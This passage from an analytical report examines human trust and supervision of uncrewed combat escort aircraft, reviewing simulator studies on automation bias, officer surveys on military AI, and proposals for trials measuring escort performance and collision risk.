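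Average trust was 3.82 on a five-point scale in the missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in the others. Participants followed bad recommendations less often, so they caught some of the errors, but they still identified significantly fewer tracks correctly than in the missions with mostly good recommendations. Putting a person in charge and giving them a way to check the machine reduced the damage from bad data but did not eliminate it.

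Participants' trust depended heavily on how a mission began. If the recommendations started well and then deteriorated, trust did not fall significantly. This form of automation bias is worrying for an escort, because an enemy may start jamming halfway through a flight. A real pilot would be even slower to notice the deterioration, since he gets no message after each decision saying whether the label was right.

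The study is limited as evidence about escort because its targets were on the ground and the alternative to a real target was a decoy, so a wrong attack wasted a weapon but did not kill friendly forces. The researchers added hostile boats to raise the workload but suspected that the boats were not demanding enough. The paper's table and text also differ on which missions had bad recommendations, although the trust scores fit the text. Both researchers work for CAE USA, a simulation and training company that paid for the study, and they recommend a trust measure from their own earlier research. The drop in accuracy is more convincing than the case for that measure, because its scores were not significantly related to performance.

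### One bad drone among four

Another simulator study tested whether one faulty CCA makes pilots distrust the rest, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory led the experiment, which Dolan (2024) describes in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each flew six scenarios with four CCAs. They watched the CCAs for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one to attack a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one CCA was unreliable.

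The pilots' trust in the reliable CCAs did not fall significantly, so they seem to have judged each aircraft separately. The unreliable CCA increased their mental workload. Giving the CCAs different names and suggesting that they had different abilities made no clear difference.

Thirteen people are too few to rule out a moderate pull-down effect. A simple comparison within a group that size is likely to detect an effect only if it is large, roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. Lyons himself said other researchers need to repeat the study.

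Judging each aircraft separately makes sense if one behaves oddly because of a damaged sensor, but it could be a mistake if the cause is software. According to Search, all variants in the CCA programme share the same core autonomy software, so an odd turn by one escort may be the first sign of a fault in all four. In that case, a pilot who kept relying on the other three would be trusting them too much. The display could show whether a fault is in one aircraft's equipment or in the shared code, if the system can distinguish them.

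### What officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Lieutenant Colonel Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges about military AI in general. The armed forces will choose future generals and admirals from these students. He reports the results in an article for the Modern War Institute. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system used in a war against a strong opponent, and rated how much they would trust it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the system, such as its purpose, precision and degree of human supervision, to estimate how much each affected the officers' trust.

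The officers trusted a system more when it had a non-lethal job, worked under human supervision and rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more when it spared civilians, protected friendly forces and complied with international law. Their trust fell sharply when a system carried out lethal strikes autonomously. The Air Force's rule on weapon release therefore matches their preferences.

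One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. In the earlier example of the quiet night, software that mislabelled 5% of the 990 harmless tracks would produce about 50 false targets. Officers who want few mistakes can still name a figure that allows a great many, which is a reason to show them expected numbers of wrongful shots instead of percentages.

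In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept misidentifications if the system contributed a lot to the mission. These cadets may supervise CCAs in the 2030s.

Neither sample was representative, as Lushenko says of the officers. The survey described hypothetical systems, and the trust people state can differ from how they behave in a cockpit. The survey is useful evidence about which rules officers would support, but it only weakly indicates whether they would notice a wrong label on an escort's display.

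### More time for the pilot, or more to watch

In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan argues that uncrewed wingmen can make attacks more careful by flying ahead, detecting threats earlier and drawing fire that pilots would otherwise have to dodge. A pilot who is not dodging missiles can compare sensor readings, look for civilians and call off the attack if in doubt. He adds that the legal duty of precaution then becomes stricter, since a pilot with more time and information has less excuse for a mistake.

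The worked example supports the first part of this argument, since the forward escort increased the time for a decision from 27 to 77 seconds. In the extra 50 seconds, a pilot could ask a controller about the unknown aircraft or send the escort closer to look. But the extra time helps only if the pilot can use it to identify the aircraft.

Search's article suggests that he often could not. Search imagines a fighter pilot flying at top speed to intercept an enemy, with time to instruct his uncrewed wingman only once every five minutes. If those moments fall at random, the chance that one comes within the 77 seconds is only about one in four. An alarm would improve the odds, but it would also interrupt the pilot at a dangerous time. The number of aircraft one person can direct depends on the task. Search puts it at one for someone landing a jet by joystick and potentially hundreds for someone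 managing patrols in fixed areas.

He wants the Air Force to write a guide to supervising such aircraft that covers every type using the same software. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, since a change that a person finds trivial can cause trouble. For example, if one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot adjusts the route, but the software may start cutting across the area. The guide would express risks as probabilities and count the supervisor's available attention as part of the risk. He thinks existing manuals and directives teach people to approve or veto actions that follow from programmed rules, but not how to judge whether a surprising action is clever or faulty.

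Search also wants operators to expect surprises and judge them on their merits. This makes sense for the route an escort takes to an enemy, because people buy such software partly for the new solutions it finds. It makes much less sense close to the fighter, where a pilot would have 3 to 6 seconds to judge a surprising turn. A guide for escorts should therefore separate actions where the software may improvise from those where any surprise counts as a fault, such as closing on a friendly aircraft. Search himself does not expect the software to control target selection or the use of weapons.

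Khachatryan's and Search's arguments are more compatible than they seem. Khachatryan accepts that jamming, deception and automation bias could cancel the benefit of flying an escort ahead, and he asks anyone who claims that benefit to prove it in trials with jamming, decoys, civilian traffic and poor satellite navigation. Search describes the supervision that such trials would have to include. Until someone runs them, the extra seconds gained by flying ahead remain a plausible benefit, while the simulator studies already provide some evidence of the demand on the pilot's attention. It would be reasonable to give a pilot one escort at first, and more only after trials show that he still catches wrong labels.

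### Nobody has published a score for escort

None of these flights and studies measured how well an uncrewed jet protects another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues analysed formation flight, the F-16 simulator study was about attacks on air defences, and the pilots in Lyons's study chose a drone to strike a ground target. The missile shots and the Gripen trials most resemble interception, which is only part of an escort's job.

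Most research on machine-learned air combat has also had aims other than escort. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) draws on studies of dogfights, combat beyond visual range and pilot training. A program that wins every dogfight can still be a bad escort if it chases an enemy and leaves the bomber undefended. Armed forces may have scored escort missions in wargames, but many wargames are classified.

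In a useful trial, testers would run the same missions with and without escorts and count protected aircraft lost, attackers stopped, friendly or civilian aircraft wrongly targeted, and near collisions. They would cut the data link without warning in some missions and send unannounced friendly jets into others. Most of the missions could be simulated, with enough real flights to check that the simulated radars and links behave like real ones.

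Near collisions deserve as much attention as wrongful shots, because a large fleet would risk collisions every day in peacetime training. If 500 CCAs each flew 100 times a year beside crewed aircraft, one collision in 10,000 flights would mean five a year. The Air Force would need about 30,000 flights without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. Four aircraft at Emerald Flag cannot fly that many, so most of the evidence will have to come from simulation, near misses and the early years of service.
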